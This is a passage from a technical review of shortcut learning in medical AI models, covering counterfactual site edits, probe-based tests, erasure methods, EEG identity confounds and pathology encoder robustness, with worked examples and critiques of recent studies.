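Suppose, with invented figures, that the hippocampus has an average volume of 3.0 ml and a standard deviation of 0.2 ml at site A, and that the figures at site B are 2.8 and 0.3. A simple version of the method would convert a volume of 3.2 ml from A as follows:

1. **Abduction** works out what is specific to the person. This volume is one standard deviation above A's average.
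2. **Action** sets the site to B and keeps the person's position of +1.
3. **Prediction** calculates the new volume, 2.8 + 0.3 = 3.1 ml.

The same steps can produce whole images. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) generated counterfactual brain MRI scans and chest X-rays from an assumed diagram of which variables influence which. The variables in its brain model included the type of MRI sequence, which is an acquisition setting.

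*Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis* (Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) tests a Parkinson's disease classifier for shortcuts, using MRI scans of 426 people with the disease and 409 healthy people from nine sites. After training the classifier, the team trained a causal generative model to produce counterfactual versions of the values in the classifier's penultimate layer. Because the edits changed these values rather than the scans, the test is closely related to erasure. The team removed two attributes, site and sex, separately.

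Removing site lowered the classifier's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.65, which is more than a third of its margin above chance. Removing sex changed it by only 0.004. The team concludes that the classifier used site as a shortcut and did not use sex. The small change for sex also shows that passing the internal values through the generative model does not by itself lower the AUROC much.

These figures do not show how many patients' predictions changed. If an edit lowered everyone's score equally, the AUROC would stay the same, but fewer people would score above a fixed threshold. An edit could also raise some scores and lower others with little net effect on the ranking. The figure of 0.004 is therefore good evidence that sex contributed little to accuracy, but weaker evidence that it never affected an individual's prediction. Counting the changed predictions and plotting the change in each person's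 score would show whether it did.

### When the edit changes more than the site

The fall of 0.09 measures shortcut use only if removing the site information left the signs of Parkinson's disease intact. A generative model, like LEACE, can remove some of those signs along with the site information when the proportion of patients differs between sites.

Suppose two sites have identical scanners, and the hippocampus averages 2.6 ml in patients and 3.0 ml in healthy people. If patients make up 80% of the people at site A and 20% at site B, the site averages are 2.68 and 2.92 ml. A generative model without access to the diagnosis would attribute this 0.24 ml difference to the site. Using the model to convert a patient's scan from site A to site B would then raise a volume of 2.60 ml to 2.84 ml. A classifier that labels every volume below 2.80 ml as diseased would change its answer, even though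 it uses no information about the scanner.

In the 2023 study, Vigneshwaran and colleagues left the diagnosis out of the flow so that the method would work on unlabelled scans and the labels would not leak into the test. They wanted to make data from different sites comparable, not to audit a classifier. For an audit, the generative model should include the diagnosis as a separate influence on the measurements, and this approach has the same benefits and limits as TC-LEACE.

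Cruder edits have the same problem. *Quality-Control Policies Shape Model Behaviour in Computational Pathology* (2026) examined slides that carried marks from the scanner. In one of its slide-level analyses, removing regions that a quality-control model had classed as mostly background cut the mean predicted probability of a tumour from 0.928 to 0.084. The prediction clearly depended on those regions, but the paper does not attribute the change to the marks because the removal did not follow their hand-drawn outlines.

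A mask can limit unintended changes to an image when the clue is in one place. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, generate images with a feature such as a pacemaker added or removed, and restrict the changes to a small area so that the rest of the image stays largely the same. This method is better suited to the metal markers on chest X-rays than to scanner noise. Zech and colleagues could identify the source of an X-ray from most of its regions, so an edit that removes every trace of the hospital has to change most of the image, including the lungs.

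### When the edit changes too little

An edit can also leave site information behind, in which case an unchanged prediction is weak evidence that the network does not use the site. *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (2026) tested methods that make brain scans from different sites look alike. One probe identified the site with a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on the original scans but 0.20 on scans converted by CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style to another. However, probes trained on converted scans reached balanced accuracies of 0.87 to 0.91. The conversion had changed the site information enough to make the first probe fail, but had not removed it.

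A network could fail on converted scans for the same reason as the old probe, or it could use traces that survived the conversion, so researchers should train new probes on the edited images before they interpret the network's response. If the edit is meant to give an image the traces of another site, a classifier trained on real images from both sites should also assign the edited image to that site.

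Pohl (2025), in *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation*, compares six generative models on five criteria. They can be put as follows for a change of scanner:

- **Composition:** if the requested scanner is the original one, the image comes back unchanged.
- **Reversibility:** changing the scanner and then changing it back restores the original image.
- **Realism:** the result looks like a real scan.
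- **Effectiveness:** the image acquires the features of the requested scanner.
- **Minimality:** nothing else changes more than necessary.

An image can meet the realism criterion and still be the wrong counterfactual. In the hippocampus example, 2.84 ml is a plausible volume, but it is wrong for that patient.

A stricter test of generated images is to compare their effects with those of real changes of scanner. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) generated mammograms as they would have looked on other scanners and compared the change in the classifiers' AUROC with the change on real images from those scanners. The two changes had the same direction in 96% of combinations of classifier and scanner. Their sizes had a correlation of 0.69, but the generated images underestimated the real change, especially for one scanner model. Conventional stress tests predicted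 little loss of performance. Real images from another scanner may also show different patients, so faulty edits may not explain the whole underestimate. Still, a small effect on generated images does not rule out a larger effect from a real change of scanner.

Researchers can check a counterfactual test on artificial data, where they know the right answer. MIDAS's *Parkinson's Classification and the Hidden Traps of Multi-Site Data*, an account of a University of Michigan talk by Wilms, describes SIMBA, a tool that generates brain MRI scans with known shortcut features. Researchers can train one classifier on scans where the feature correlates with the label and another on scans where it does not, then check whether the test distinguishes the two classifiers. A test that passes this check could still fail on real scanner traces, which may be fainter and more spread out.

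### Removing a cue partway through the network

Some researchers replace a cue's internal traces while the network processes an image. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, found that the timing of the replacement matters. They trained two kinds of image classifier on Waterbirds, where the cue is the background, and UrbanCars, where the cues are the background and a second object that often appears with a given type of car. They had two versions of each image, one with the cue and one without.

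They ran the classifier on both versions and saved its internal values. At a chosen layer l, they replaced the values at the cue's location with those from the cue-free run, then let the remaining layers finish. The share of the cue's effect that this removed is

W_l = (score with the cue − score after replacement) / (score with the cue − score without the cue).

Suppose the score for the predicted class is 6 with the cue and 2 without it. If replacement at an early layer lowers the score from 6 to 3, it removes three quarters of the cue's effect, so W is 0.75. If replacement at a later layer lowers the score only to 5.5, W is 0.125.

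In 86% to 93% of the image and cue pairs, W fell to a low value and stayed there for several layers. The median starting point was 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the dataset and classifier type. By then, the cue's influence had spread to other parts of the representation. Wang and Lu call this evidence lock-in.

The experiment supports the claim that replacing the values at the cue's original location late in the network does not remove information that earlier layers have already copied elsewhere. This is narrower than the paper's subtitle, which states that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed". In a vision transformer that reads its answer from the class token, replacing the image patches after the last layer cannot change the answer. Some loss of control is therefore guaranteed by design, and the informative result is how early the loss begins.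 The percentages don't show how often classifiers use such cues, because Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which removing the cue from the image had lowered the score by at least a set amount.

Removing the background cue from the Waterbirds images themselves had the effects expected of a shortcut. Accuracy rose from 75.8% to 85.7% on the worst combination of bird and background, where the background had misled the classifier, and fell from 98.1% to 93.0% on birds with their usual background, where it had helped.

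If a site clue is in one place, like the metal marker, an edit deep in the network that leaves the prediction unchanged is not evidence that the network ignores the clue. Scanner noise has no single location, so researchers would have to change the image or replace all the values at a layer. If later layers have no other input, replacing every value with its counterpart from the site-free image gives exactly the prediction for that image, which is equivalent to editing the image.

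The depth at which a shortcut's features appear in a network may be informative. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation between this depth, the shortcut's visual complexity and how much the network relies on the shortcut.

### Changing the correlation in the training data

Researchers who control the training data can create the conditions for a shortcut and then remove them. Zech and colleagues did this for hospitals in their controlled pneumonia experiment, and Wong and colleagues did it in their ultrasound study to check whether biased training increased the alignment between two heads' weights. If networks trained on biased data behave differently from networks trained on balanced data of similar size, and the training is otherwise the same, the correlation in the biased data caused the difference.

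Brown and colleagues varied the correlation between age and effusion in NIH chest X-rays. In the original data, patients with effusion were on average 3.1 years older than those without. They made a biased set by preferentially dropping older patients without effusion and younger patients with it, which widened the gap to 11.2 years. They made a balanced set by dropping images so that the two age distributions roughly matched. They did not alter any images, and both sets still contained young and old patients with and without effusion.

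Networks trained on the biased set stored more information about age. A linear probe predicted age from their representations with an average error of 9.18 years, compared with 11.8 years after training on the original data. Their mean AUROC for effusion was also slightly higher, at 0.901 instead of 0.882, because age had become a better clue to the label. With balanced data, the mean AUROC was 0.883, so removing the age difference did not lower it.

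The team measured unfairness by whether error rates vary with age, a criterion called separation. They fitted one logistic regression to patients with effusion and another to patients without it. Each predicts, from age alone, whether the network will flag the patient:

log-odds(flagged) = α₁ + β₁ · age, for patients with effusion,

log-odds(flagged) = α₀ + β₀ · age, for patients without it.

The separation score is (|β₁| + |β₀|)/2. It is 0 if neither the network's sensitivity nor its false-positive rate changes with age. The score compares only patients with the same diagnosis, because older patients are more likely to have effusion and a good network should flag them more often.

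A network that adds points for age flags more older people in both groups, so both slopes are positive. If both were 0.0384, a network that detects 80% of effusions at age 45 would detect 93% at age 75, but its false-positive rate would rise from 10% to 26%. Because the score uses absolute values, it cannot distinguish this pattern from one in which sensitivity falls with age and the false-positive rate rises. Reporting the signs of the two slopes would distinguish them.

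### Changing how strongly the encoder stores age

Biased and balanced training change both the correlation and the amount of stored age information. To vary the stored information on its own, Brown and colleagues attached a second head that predicts age from the same representation as the effusion head. Each head sends back a gradient, the signal that determines how training adjusts the encoder's weights θ. The team multiplied the age head's gradient by a factor λ, so that the encoder received

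∂L_effusion/∂θ + λ · ∂L_age/∂θ.

A positive λ pushes the encoder to store age more strongly. At zero, the age head has no effect on the encoder. A negative λ reverses the age gradient, so training makes age harder to predict.

For each dataset, the team trained 125 networks, using five random seeds for each of 25 values of λ. They then froze each encoder and trained a new linear probe for age, which avoids the problem that Ravichander and colleagues had with the classifier attached during training. The new probes' errors ranged from about that of a network trained directly on age to about that of always guessing the average age.

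The team calls this method shortcut testing, or ShorT. If unfairness results from a shortcut, networks that store more age information should be less fair. The test uses the Spearman rank correlation between the probe's error and the separation score, which depends only on how the networks rank on each measure. A larger probe error means less stored age information, so a shortcut should produce a negative correlation. The team left out networks with an effusion AUROC below 0.8.

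| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |
| Balanced | Roughly none | 0.116 | 0.218 (not significant) |

The results match what a shortcut would produce. Age encoding had its largest effect when age was a good clue to effusion, and no detectable effect after balancing. In the biased set, making age harder to decode roughly halved the separation score and reduced accuracy only slightly.

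The same experiment shows how little one can tell about a network's fairness from its probe score. The team picked out networks whose age probes had similar errors, between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The 24 trained on balanced data had a mean separation of 0.0016, and the 43 trained on biased data had a mean of 0.0384, 24 times as high. The two ranges were far apart. Brown and colleagues describe the higher figure as a 47% disparity in performance per decade of age, but their calculation gives a 47% change in odds, which would raise a sensitivity of 80% to 85%.

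The weak correlation in the original data is harder to interpret. Reducing age encoding there slightly improved fairness but also lowered overall performance, which can itself reduce the separation score. For example, a network that has lost all information about its patients flags patients of every age at the same rate, which gives a separation of 0. Excluding the worst networks reduces this problem but does not remove it. A useful control would suppress an unrelated variable until accuracy fell by the same amount, then check whether separation fell by as much.

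For patients' race, accuracy explains the result less easily. The team trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on CheXpert X-rays and varied how strongly the networks encoded whether a patient was Black or White. This time they measured encoding by the probe's AUROC, so a shortcut should produce a positive correlation. The correlation was 0.469. Some of the networks were fairer than the original and just as accurate.

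### Unfairness without a detected shortcut

The method can also suggest that a shortcut is not the main cause of unfairness, as it did when Brown and colleagues applied it to a network that identifies skin conditions from photographs. All the usual warning signs of an age shortcut were present. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, and the network strongly encoded age, with a probe error of 9.58 years compared with 13.29 for guessing the average. Its recognition of acne was also very uneven across ages, with separation scores of 0.0576 to 0.0755 and much lower sensitivity in older patients.

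Yet varying the age encoding did not change fairness systematically (rank correlation −0.177, p = 0.075). The team suggests other possible causes of unfairness, such as acne looking different in older patients, too few examples from some groups, or uneven label quality. If so, more training examples or better labels might help more than removing age information.

This case is less clear than the contrast with the chest X-rays suggests. The correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that the team counts as evidence of a shortcut in the original effusion data, and samples of about 100 networks are too small to distinguish the two reliably. The result rules out a relationship as strong as the one after biased training, but there could still be a weak age shortcut.

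### Using shortcut testing for recording sites

The main experiments used age, and applying the method to recording site requires several assumptions. Sites have no natural order, so researchers can't calculate a slope across them as they can for years of age. The experiment on race is a better template because it compares error rates between two groups. With many hospitals, researchers would compare sensitivity and false-positive rates across all of them, and each hospital would need enough patients and healthy people to make both rates reliable. Brown and colleagues warn that the method can mislead when some groups are small.

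Training must also be able to vary the amount of stored site information widely. This could be difficult, since Rahbar decoded site almost perfectly from untrained brain encoders. If reversing the gradient lowered a site probe's AUROC only from 0.99 to 0.97, finding no correlation between site information and fairness would show very little. Researchers should use new nonlinear probes to check the low end of the range.

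The reversed gradient also has to remove site information without removing signs of disease. It is least likely to do so where site and diagnosis are strongly correlated, which is also where a shortcut is most likely. Milder cases or less careful labels at one hospital can also make error rates differ between hospitals. If these differences in cases and labels are the same for every network, they should not by themselves produce a correlation between the gaps in error rates and site encoding. This is an advantage of comparing networks over comparing hospitals' error rates in a single network.

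The method's definition of a shortcut is also narrower. Brown and colleagues count an effect as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, because age can be a legitimate clue to disease. A scanner's make is not a legitimate clue, even if using it raises accuracy at the hospitals that supplied the data. If using site information affects fairness, it should therefore count as a shortcut even when it improves accuracy.

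### New networks and the network under audit

Even a clear result from retraining applies to the training setup rather than to any one network. Brown and colleagues state that their method tests whether shortcut learning is present in that setup and does not measure how strong it is. Many of their 125 networks stored far more age information than ordinary training produces. Those networks could produce the correlation even if networks trained normally, with λ at zero, made little use of age.

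Training on artificial data can make the new networks less like the original. *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features*, for example, created a shortcut by adding a patch to training images and found that different patch patterns affected a network's layers differently. A network's response to an obvious patch therefore may not predict its response to scanner noise.

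Networks trained by the same method can also differ by chance. In Sevetlidis's bird experiments, worst-group accuracy varied widely between such runs. If reliance on hospital information varies as much, an auditor could train five new networks, find a shortcut in most of them, and still not know whether the hospital's own network has it.

An outside auditor of a commercial or foundation model often lacks the training data and cannot repeat the training. The auditor can still freeze the encoder and train new heads on biased and balanced data, as Kömen and colleagues did with tumour classifiers. But auditing the existing head requires running the existing network, ideally on recordings of the same patients or specimens made with different equipment.

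## Can the probe itself learn the shortcut?

A probe, like any other classifier, can learn a shortcut. If researchers train a probe to predict diagnosis from a representation, and scanner and diagnosis were correlated in the training data, the probe may rely on information about the scanner instead.

A hospital that freezes a foundation model and trains a logistic regression on its output to detect a disease has built a probe. Even if the encoder's pretraining included no diagnoses, the probe can still learn the shortcut when the hospital trains it.

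Ordinary test scores may give no warning. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, has a simple example, put here in medical terms. Let T be 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for healthy people, and let N be 1 for one scanner and 0 for the other. Compare the scores

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN,

with α between 0 and 1. Under s₂, every patient scores at least 1 and every healthy person at most α, so both scores have an AUROC of 1. But a change of scanner moves s₂ by α. If α is 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 works perfectly for s₁, while under s₂ it flags every healthy person on the first scanner.

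### Heads trained on biased slides

*Do Center Biases Propagate?* (Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six frozen pathology encoders. Each of its four slide collections came from two medical centres and had two classes, such as benign and malignant. For each collection, the researchers trained heads on sets of equal size in which the link between class and centre ranged from none to complete, and always tested them on slides without that link.

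They measured the link with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. If both classes and both centres are equally common, a V of 0.5 means that 75% of the malignant slides come from one centre and 75% of the benign slides from the other.

Balanced accuracy fell as V rose. The six encoders, four of which had learned from images alone, stayed the same throughout, so the fall came from what the heads had learned. The encoder still affects how easily a head goes wrong. In a similar experiment, *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* found that heads kept more of their above-chance accuracy when tissue biology influenced the encoder's distances more than the centre did.

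Carretero and colleagues summarise each encoder and head by the area under the curve of balanced accuracy against V. On the CAMELYON16 lymph node slides, the encoder CONCH scored 79.1 with one design of head and 66.2 with another. But the area mixes accuracy with robustness. A head whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 90% to 50% scores 70, the same as one that stays at 70%.

That also makes their result for ComBat hard to interpret. The correction lowered the area in 34 of the 48 combinations of encoder, head and dataset, and the average drop over all 48 was 0.63 points. It may have failed to remove the shortcut or removed useful information about the tissue.

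### A probe for something it has never seen

A probe for a diagnosis can score well by using a correlated feature instead, just as a site probe can score well by using only the diagnosis. Kumar and colleagues trained probes for a concept on representations that lacked the concept's own feature but contained the task feature. Accuracy was about 50% when the concept was unrelated to the task feature, and rose as the two became more correlated.

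Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found something similar in photographs, using an ImageNet network and 148 concepts such as "dog" and "car". For a concept such as "horse", they first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected 50 horseless images that this probe had wrongly classified as showing horses, and trained a second probe to separate them from other horseless images, so its training images contained no horses. Averaged over all the concepts, these second probes still reached 74% accuracy at telling images with the concept from images without it, compared with 81% for ordinary probes.

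The weight vectors of the two probes had an average cosine of 0.62. Some of that similarity comes from the experiment's design, since the first probe chose the second one's training images. It's also unclear how much of the 74% comes from backgrounds, because cows share legs and fur with horses as well as fields. The experiment does show that 81% accuracy is weak evidence that a probe has found "horse" rather than a mixture of things that tend to go with horses.

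### Recognising the patient instead of the illness

In EEG, the nuisance information can be the person's identity. In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) examined the encoders LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE on four small datasets. For the clinical head, they used a logistic regression on frozen representations of five-second windows and averaged its probabilities over each recording. They kept all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set.

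| Task | People | Does the label change within a person? | Variance between people | Variance between labels | Balanced accuracy of the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic or rest | 36 | Yes | 27–30% | 1–2% | 0.71–0.76 |
| Sleep-deprived or rested | 36 | Yes | 31–39% | 0.5–2% | 0.54–0.56 |
| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 65 | No | 46–59% | 5–7% | 0.75–0.81 |
| Chronic stress or not | 17 | For 3 people | 18–21% | 1–3% | 0.44–0.50 |

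The shares of variance describe the frozen representations, and those for stress leave out the three people whose label changed. Differences between people accounted for far more of the variance than differences between labels. The team reports that the share for people was 13 to 89 times what random vectors would give. Random vectors are a weak baseline, because windows from one recording resemble each other for many reasons, including how the electrodes sat that day.

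In the stress data, the label never changed between recordings for 14 of the 17 people. If the same people are in the training and test sets, a head can therefore score well by recognising a person and repeating that person's label. An earlier evaluation that split the data this way had reported a balanced accuracy of 0.9047. When Lin and colleagues put different people in the training and test sets, the three encoders scored between 0.43 and 0.50, whether frozen or fine-tuned. The best of their other baselines reached about 0.55.

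Having the same people in the training and test sets may not explain the whole gap. The 0.9047 came from the best of four random splits, the worst of which gave 0.67, and the two evaluations used different training procedures. Still, the newer results provide no evidence that these encoders can detect stress in people who weren't in the training data.

A head can still learn a shortcut when the training and test sets contain different people, because a new patient may resemble some of the people in the training set. If the patients in a small study happen to differ from the controls in a stable trait unrelated to the illness, the head can use that trait, and the test set from the same study may well share the difference.

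### The background spectrum

Lin and colleagues looked for the part of the signal that identifies people. EEG power falls smoothly as frequency rises, and brain rhythms such as alpha waves stand out as peaks above this background. They modelled the power P at frequency f as

log₁₀ P(f) = b − χ log₁₀ f + peaks,

where b sets the height of the background and χ its slope. Both are fairly stable within a person. To remove the background, they divided the signal's amplitude at each frequency by the fitted curve, turned the result back into a recording, and ran it through the encoder.

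For LaBraM and CBraMod, this lowered the accuracy of a linear probe for identity by 9 to 19 percentage points on all four datasets. Removing the peaks instead changed the accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so the conversion itself did not cause the drop. REVE's identity probe, which was at least 93% accurate, lost at most 1.2 points.

This result supports the claim that the background carries some of the identity information. The team goes further and reads it as a sign that LaBraM and CBraMod encode identity and background along shared directions, but the experiment did not compare those directions. Much of the identity information also remained after the background was removed. The accuracy of LaBraM's probe on the arithmetic data fell from 88% to 69%, while guessing among 36 people would give 3%. The Alzheimer's heads do not seem to have relied mainly on the background, because removing it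 changed their accuracy by no more than about 3 points in either direction.

The effect of erasing identity from the representation with LEACE depended on the label. On the arithmetic data, erasure raised the heads' accuracy by 6 to 12 points. Each person in that dataset supplied recordings in both states, so identity could not predict the label and only added noise.

For Alzheimer's disease, the same edit would remove the information a linear head needs to predict the diagnosis. Each group's average representation is a weighted average of its members' averages, so if erasure makes everyone's average equal, the patient and control averages become equal too. More recordings of the same people would not change this, because their diagnosis stays the same.

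### A measure of nuisance sensitivity

A head's AUROC does not show how far it depends on a nuisance. Klein measures that by editing the input so that only the nuisance changes:

CF_N = (average change in the score when N changes) / (average score for T = 1 − average score for T = 0).

The sign is positive if the score moves towards the class that went with the new value of N in training. The averages in the denominator come from data in which T and N are unrelated. A value of 0 means the edits cause no net shift, and a value of 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target would. For the score s₂ above, CF_N is α.

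Klein built a synthetic model to show where the sensitivity comes from:

x = Tu + Nv + ε.

The representation x has 256 entries. The vectors u and v have length 1 and give the directions of the target and the nuisance, and ε is random noise. Changing the nuisance adds or subtracts exactly v. For a probe with weights w, that edit changes the score by w·v, while a change in the target shifts the average score by w·u, so

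CF_N = (w·v)/(w·u).

A short calculation for the simplest probe shows two ways for this to go wrong. The probe's weights are the difference between the two classes' average representations. Let ρ be the share of training examples in which T and N agree, with both classes equally common, and let c = u·v be the overlap of the two directions. Then w = u + (2ρ − 1)v, and

CF_N = (c + 2ρ − 1) / (1 + (2ρ − 1)c).

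**Correlation in the training data.** If the directions don't overlap, c is 0 and the sensitivity is 2ρ − 1. The sensitivity is then 0 when target and nuisance are unrelated and 0.8 when they agree in 90% of examples. In Klein's simulation, it rose from about 0 to about 0.75 for every standard type of probe, including logistic regression.

If target and nuisance are unrelated in training, ρ is 0.5 and the sensitivity equals c. Balanced data do not help, because the nuisance moves the representation towards the other class. A scanner that makes lungs look cloudier, for example, would move the representation towards "fluid" in a probe for fluid. In the simulation, sensitivity rose by 0.83 to 0.87 as the overlap between the target and nuisance directions grew, while the AUROC of the standard probes changed by at most 0.03.

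A probe can avoid the overlap by using only the part of u at right angles to v, but it then loses signal. At an overlap of 0.7, 71% of u's length remains. Whether the sacrifice pays depends on the noise. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, the least-squares probe trained on balanced data has

CF_N = c(1 − k)/(1 − kc²), where k = 0.25/(σ² + 0.25).

With c = 0.7, this gives 0.62 when σ² is 1 and 0.05 when σ² is 0.01. When the target is hard to read, the most accurate probe also uses the nuisance information.

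### What happened with real text

Klein then tested probes on the internal states of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one task, the target was whether a restaurant review praised the service, and the nuisance was whether it praised the food. The two agreed in 90% of the training data. The table covers only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, to within 0.01. The best AUROCs were between 0.966 and 0.998.

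| Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | Words such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| Negative product review | Words such as "I" | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

With one of these Qwen probes, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score 83% of the way to the other class. Choosing the most accurate probe does not protect against this, because the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity among competitive probes ranged from −0.61 to 0.38, depending on the task and model.

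The two product-review tasks help separate the effect of the training data from natural associations. Negative reviews contain more negations than positive ones but use first-person words about as often. Yet under the same artificial correlation, probes became more sensitive to first-person words than to negation. A probe can therefore learn to rely on a nuisance that is linked to the target only in its training set.

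Real text differed from the synthetic model in several ways:

- The same training correlation produced a sensitivity of about 0.75 in the simulation but anything from 0.02 to 0.83 in text.
- In the restaurant reviews, the directions for food and service had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83. This roughly predicted the sensitivity of the class-average probes trained on balanced data, but the logistic probes that Klein selected for accuracy had only 0.13 for Qwen and about 0 for Gemma. The noise formula suggests why, since the target was much easier to read than in the simulation.
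- Every synthetic edit shifts the score equally. Real edits can push it up in one review and down in another. For Qwen on balanced restaurant reviews, the typical net shift was 0.07, but the typical absolute shift was 0.25.

The edits are also imperfect. People wrote the edits for the restaurant reviews, a language model wrote the rest, and two language models screened all of them. The figures for negation are the least certain. Two other language models judged 12% and 22% of a sample of the accepted negation edits to be faulty, for example because they had changed the strength of the opinion.

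### Testing on a dataset the probe has not seen

Testing a probe on a whole dataset or hospital left out of its training prevents it from scoring well by recognising where a recording came from. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this test to linear probes that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal states. The prompts came from 18 public datasets, two of which Fomin merged for the test, leaving 17. Six of these contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so for those 11 a probe could label a prompt correctly just by identifying its source.

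With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out of training. Across four language models, this gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. A classifier could identify the source dataset from the same internal states with 89% accuracy.

The gap does not measure shortcut use, because a new dataset may contain attacks unlike those in the others, and a probe can miss them without having learned any shortcut. The 0.912 also pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may not match. When Fomin deleted 14 features that had seemed to depend on particular datasets, the pooled AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the gap.

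Fomin tried to remove the information about the source by projecting out the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset, but this lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points overall. The effect ranged from a gain of 21 points on one dataset to a loss of 34 on another. Projecting out random directions made almost no difference. The useful and misleading directions evidently overlap, as in Klein's synthetic model. None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried closed the gap.

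Testing on a held-out hospital can also miss a shortcut that all the hospitals share. If every hospital in a study uses portable X-ray machines for its sickest patients, a head that detects the machine will do well at the held-out hospital too.

### Balancing the training data

Training the probe on data in which target and nuisance are unrelated removes most of the effect of correlation. In Klein's experiments, the net sensitivity of the most accurate probes fell to within 0.08 of zero for occupation and for both product-review tasks. It still reached 0.28 for Qwen on the restaurant reviews.

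Balancing requires examples of every combination of target and nuisance, and it usually means discarding data. It also requires labels for the nuisance, so it cannot correct for one that nobody recorded.

If researchers have only correlated data, they can still choose the probe more carefully. Klein suggests choosing by AUROC on only the cases where target and nuisance disagree. In a hospital study, these would be the sick patients from the scanner used mostly for healthy people, and the healthy people from the other scanner. The table gives the average sensitivity for Qwen under three ways of choosing the probe. The last column adds probes that Klein trained after erasing the nuisance directions.

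| Target and nuisance | Highest AUROC overall | Highest AUROC where the two disagree | The same, with erased probes included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Overall AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on average. The score on cases where the nuisance and the label disagree is not safe to use alone, because a probe that always predicted the opposite of the label the nuisance suggests would get a perfect score.

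### Changing one thing at a time

The most direct test keeps the trained probe fixed and changes its input. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), which studies a robot that follows written instructions, uses two terms that help here. A variable is weakly decodable if a linear probe predicts it on new data like the training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, also predicts it correctly after researchers change the inputs on which the variable depends. For example, if a probe is trained to report the height of the object named in the instruction, and that object is always a red mug, the probe could learn to track the mug and ignore the instruction. It would then still report the mug's height when the instruction named a blue bowl.

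Their own probe predicted how much of a task the robot still had to do, with an R² of 0.95. But when they replaced "put the pear onto the plate" with "put the apple onto the plate", the probe's output hardly changed. The robot behaved similarly, still reaching for the original object in all 10 trials with a changed instruction.

The team then trained a new probe on data that also included changed instructions, labelled as "no progress yet". Its output did respond to the changes, but its R² on ordinary data fell to 0.33, partly because it used a deeper layer, where progress was harder to read. The "no progress yet" labels were also assumed, since nobody had run the robot on the changed tasks. The new probe might have learned to detect when an instruction does not fit what the robot is doing, instead of measuring progress.

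Even when a probe decodes a signal well, the robot may not use it. To test this, the team shifted the robot's internal state along the first probe's direction. The shift did not change the robot's actions to those of a later stage in the task, but the team tried only one direction, one layer and one size of shift.

A clinical head should be tested with both kinds of change. Its output should stay the same when only the scanner changes and move when only the illness changes. A head can pass one test and fail the other. One that gives everyone the same score passes the scanner test but fails the illness test. In Klein's restaurant reviews, all the most accurate probes responded properly when the opinion of the service changed, but their sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

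Rescanned slides provide the first kind of change. The second is harder to obtain because it requires recordings of the same person, on the same equipment, with and without the condition. Researchers can get these for mental arithmetic or sleep loss, but not for dementia. For such diagnoses, Lin and colleagues recommend checking the features a classifier head relies on against independent physiological evidence. One candidate for such evidence in Alzheimer's disease is a slower and weaker alpha rhythm at the back of the head.

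## Does a lower site score mean a model that works better at new sites?

Testing a model at hospitals that supplied none of its training data requires new recordings and reliable diagnoses. A site probe requires neither, so a low site score would be useful if it predicted good performance at new hospitals. Researchers have looked for this relationship among existing models, and have also trained models to store less information about a nuisance variable to see whether that helps. Few of these studies include new hospitals, and the largest that does is mainly about fairness.

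### Pathology encoders with high and low site scores

*A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* compared 20 pathology encoders on the lymph node slides in PathoROB, the benchmark that ranks encoders by robustness index. It used nearest-neighbour classifiers to predict both tumour and medical centre from the same vectors. The table gives the classifiers' balanced accuracy for four of the encoders and for DINOv2-B, which was trained on everyday photographs.

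| Encoder | Tumour or normal | Medical centre | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.806 |
| CONCHv1.5 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.774 |
| UNI | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.108 |
| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.013 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.561 |

Across the 20 pathology encoders, the rank correlation between the centre score and the robustness index was −0.95. Some of this correlation comes from how the two measures are defined, since both depend on which patches are neighbours. Neither measures how well a classifier works at a new hospital.

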